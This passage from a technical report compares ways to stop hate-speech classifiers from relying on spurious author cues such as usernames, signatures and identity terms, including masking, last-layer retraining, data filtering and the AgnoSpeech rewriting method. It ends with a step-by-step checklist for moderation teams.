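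| Other spurious tokens masked | 72.8% | 16.5% | 63.9% | 23.2% |

Masking identity terms halved the false positives, while deleting the terms reduced false positives by only about a quarter. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that when a term is deleted, the neighbouring words take on its association with hate. Masking instead attaches the association to the placeholder, which does not appear in any test post.

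Masking identity terms lowered F1 by about two points on other platforms, and by more in some cases. When a model trained on Twitter classified Stormfront posts, masking cut false positives from 40.2% to 11.6% and F1 from 67.7% to 63.1%. Hate speech by definition attacks a protected group, so a post that names one is more likely to be hateful on any platform. A model that gives these words less weight raises fewer false alarms, but it probably also misses more hateful posts. Ramponi and Tonelli regard the lower score as the real performance of a fairer model. Removing a signature shouldn't lower F1 on other platforms, because a signature has no predictive value there.

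On other platforms, masking the 82 tokens unrelated to identity left average F1 almost unchanged and reduced false positives by half a point, but deleting them increased false positives by two points. This is weak evidence about formatting residue, because the 82 tokens did not include "rt" or "[user]".

Deleting signatures from both the training posts and new posts is probably safer than masking them. If a program also masks signatures in new posts, and only some people have signatures it can detect, the placeholder itself becomes a cue. Deleting a signature also leaves the sentence intact, whereas deleting a word like "women" often breaks it.

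### Retraining the last layer

Some methods leave the text alone and change how the model uses it. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is based on the idea that a network may have learned the right features but given them the wrong weights. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using pictures of birds whose background matched the type of bird 95% of the time. The network's accuracy on its worst group was 73.8%, but rose to 93.7% when they removed the backgrounds from the test pictures. This showed that the network could recognise the birds but had relied too much on the backgrounds.

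DFR trains the whole network normally, then replaces the last layer with a logistic regression fitted on a smaller dataset in which every combination of cue and label is equally common. For a signature, the four groups would be disruptive and constructive posts, each with and without it. The signature doesn't predict the label in this balanced set, so giving it weight no longer improves the fit.

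On Civil Comments, each group pairs one of two labels with a mention of one of eight identities. DFR raised worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, from 55.6% to 70.1%, but lowered average accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%. Just Train Twice, which retrains the model with extra weight on the examples it got wrong, reached 69.3% on the worst group and 91.1% on average, which would make it the better choice for many moderators.

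DFR also needs examples in every group, which is a serious obstacle for author cues. The invented dataset has only two constructive posts with the signature, so four equal groups would contain only eight posts. Retraining the last layer also can't recover a useful feature that earlier layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that selecting features from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

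DFR normally requires people to label the groups by hand. Ravuru and Srivastava replaced this step with the patterns that UNMASK had found and tested. A program sorts the training posts by pattern and label. It then draws equal numbers from each group, pools the samples for all the patterns, and retrains the last layer.

Without hand-made group labels, BERT's score on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, and RoBERTa's rose from 55.7% to 72.1%. Ravuru and Srivastava describe this as matching the 70.1% for DFR with hand-made labels. They took that figure from the earlier paper and did not rerun DFR under the same conditions, so the small advantage over it doesn't mean much.

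They also tested simpler ways of choosing the groups for BERT:

| Groups used for retraining | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Ten words with the highest PMI | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| High-PMI words that passed UNMASK's statistical tests | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| UNMASK's nine patterns | 71.8% | 91.0% |

The ten words in the second row were all insults, yet balancing the data around them still produced nearly half of UNMASK's gain on average, though the result varied a lot between runs. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training the last layer on equal numbers of toxic and harmless posts. A useful control would be to balance the two labels without using any patterns.

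The best method also depends on the task. On sentence pairs, retraining only BERT's last layer lowered accuracy by 3.4 points with no compensating improvement. Some methods can overcorrect, as with the debiased toxicity model that treated identity terms as signs of harmlessness. It is therefore worth checking toxic and harmless posts separately for each group.

A program could easily use an author's known signature as a pattern, but Ravuru and Srivastava did not test this. They acknowledge that their method can't capture biases of topic and style, which are the parts of an author's identity that remain after cleaning.

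### Filtering posts or training against a known bias

Another possible remedy is to train on posts that are hard to classify, since posts with a strong cue are usually easy. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, 2020), a University of Washington thesis, compares this kind of data filtering with debiased training.

Debiased training uses two models at once. One receives only a count of the tweet's words that appear on a list of swear words, slurs and identity terms, while the other receives the whole tweet. The first model already accounts for what the listed words predict, so the second learns more from the rest of the text. After training, Zhou discarded the first model and used only the second.

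Zhou tried several ways of filtering the training tweets down to a third. The most successful kept the "hard" tweets, those whose correct labels a model was least confident in during training.

| Training method | Accuracy | False positives on tweets with identity terms | False positives on tweets with swear words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all tweets | 94.2% | 10.2% | 64.7% |
| Debiased, all tweets | 90.4% | 11.2% | 44.6% |
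| Ordinary, random third | 94.1% | 9.3% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary, hard third | 94.5% | 6.3% | 62.0% |

Debiased training greatly reduced false alarms about swear words but lowered accuracy by nearly four points, and it did not help with identity terms. Filtering helped with identity terms without lowering accuracy, but it barely changed the result for swear words.

The case for filtering is also weaker than it appears in this table. When Ramponi and Tonelli kept only the third of their training posts on which the model's confidence varied most, average false positives on other platforms rose from 23.6% to 26.0%. Zhou had found a modest improvement with a similar selection. The two studies share a Twitter dataset, but Ramponi and Tonelli removed duplicates, used a smaller model and counted abusive tweets as non-hateful.

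Hard posts are also more likely to be mislabeled, so with labels as noisy as Ruster's, filtering could leave a training set with a high proportion of errors.

Zhou's tests on dialect come closer to testing an author cue, because dialect is a habit of writing rather than a short list of words. A model trained the ordinary way wrongly flagged 16.8% of the harmless tweets that a program had identified as African American English. Debiased training reduced this to 16.1%, and training on the hard third of the data reduced it to 13.7%. But on a separate set of tweets whose authors had reported their race, these methods did not consistently narrow the gap between how often the model flagged tweets by Black authors and tweets by white authors.

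Correcting the labels worked slightly better. Zhou used GPT-3 to translate tweets labelled toxic from African American English into white-aligned English, and changed the label if a classifier judged the translation harmless. False positives fell to 12.7%, and F1 dropped by less than a point. The new labels were noisy too, and Zhou presents the experiment only as a proof of concept. But for a dataset like Ruster's, having people relabel some of the posts would address the cause more directly than any change to the training method.

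### Rewriting posts to hide the author

AgnoSpeech, which Meisenbacher and colleagues developed, is aimed at authorship itself. It rewrites each post in up to three steps:

1. It removes names, usernames and other direct identifiers.
2. It estimates how much each remaining word contributes to a hate speech prediction and keeps the top 60%.
3. It puts some of the deleted words back at random, to make the text easier to read.

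For example, "@ann honestly I reckon those people are all vermin" might become "those people are all vermin". This keeps the insult but removes the username and "honestly I reckon", which may be a verbal habit of the writer.

The table shows results for the more thorough of two versions, which uses all three steps. "Detection" is the share of posts that a newly trained hate speech classifier labels correctly. The probe works as it did in the researchers' first experiment. The attacker is a separate BERT model trained to predict the author from the text.

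| Data | Detection, before → after | Probe, before → after | Attacker, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 25 authors | 89.0% → 89.3% | 39.8% → 22.7% | 19.0% → 3.5% |
| Reddit, 50 authors | 86.0% → 86.8% | 21.7% → 14.8% | 13.1% → 1.9% |
| Twitter, 10 authors | 91.0% → 85.6% | 88.2% → 75.1% | 87.2% → 0.7% |

The last column greatly overstates the protection. Meisenbacher and colleagues trained the attacker only on the original posts. On Twitter it did far worse than always guessing the most common author, which suggests that it failed because the rewritten text was unfamiliar, not because the clues were gone. The probe, trained on the rewritten posts, still identified the author 75.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for always guessing the most common one.

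Detection scores on Reddit may have stayed the same partly because the labels in that dataset come from a keyword search. A method that keeps the words most predictive of hate will tend to keep the keywords that determined the label. On Twitter, where people assigned the labels, detection fell by more than five points.

The researchers score each method by taking the share of detection performance it keeps, measured relative to always guessing the more common label, and subtracting the average share of author information that remains on four measures, including the probe and the attacker. AgnoSpeech had the best average score over the three datasets, 0.50. But a standard tool that only deletes personal details scored 0.44 on the smaller Reddit set, even though the probe did no worse there than before (40.5% against 39.8%). Part of that score came from the attacker, which did much worse on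 altered text.

The second step could also preserve the cue it should remove. It keeps words that strongly influence a hate speech classifier, and in the invented dataset the signature has the largest weight. If the first step misses the signature, the second will keep it and delete harmless words instead. Training the word-scoring model on other authors' posts would reduce this risk.

AgnoSpeech takes only 0.45 to 7.5 milliseconds per post. It reduces author information, but the experiments used the same small groups of authors for training and testing. They therefore don't show whether a classifier trained on rewritten posts does better on new authors.

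### What to do about a username among the top features

A moderation team that finds a username among its classifier's highest-ranked features can start with the checks that take the least work and stop when the problem is gone.

1. Find out whose name it is. Count the people who used it and read some of the posts. The name may belong to the author or to someone whom others address, as could be the case with "edkrassen" in Wang and Culotta's toxic tweets. If many people mention the name, an author-disjoint split won't remove it from either side.
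2. Compare a random split with an author-disjoint one, keeping the training size and class balance as similar as possible. A 19-point gap, like the one Chaudhry and Lease found on the Waseem and Hovy data, calls for new data. A one-point gap suggests that deleting the name may be enough.
3. Delete the username and the rest of the signature from the training posts and from new posts, using the platform's records to find them. Then retrain and read the feature list again, since Ruster's "oct" and "utc" show that fragments can survive.
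4. Calculate each author's share of each class. If one person dominates, add posts by other people, or harmless posts by the same person, before resorting to a cap. Arango and colleagues' cap removed more than two thirds of their hateful tweets.
5. Take both hateful and harmless posts from any new source, and report false positives alongside F1. In the same experiment, F1 for hateful SemEval tweets more than doubled while the classifiers came to flag most of the harmless ones.
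6. If performance on new authors is still poor, try retraining the last layer or rewriting the posts, and keep the change only if it improves the author-disjoint score. The evidence for last-layer retraining comes mainly from identity terms, and AgnoSpeech has no published test on unseen authors.
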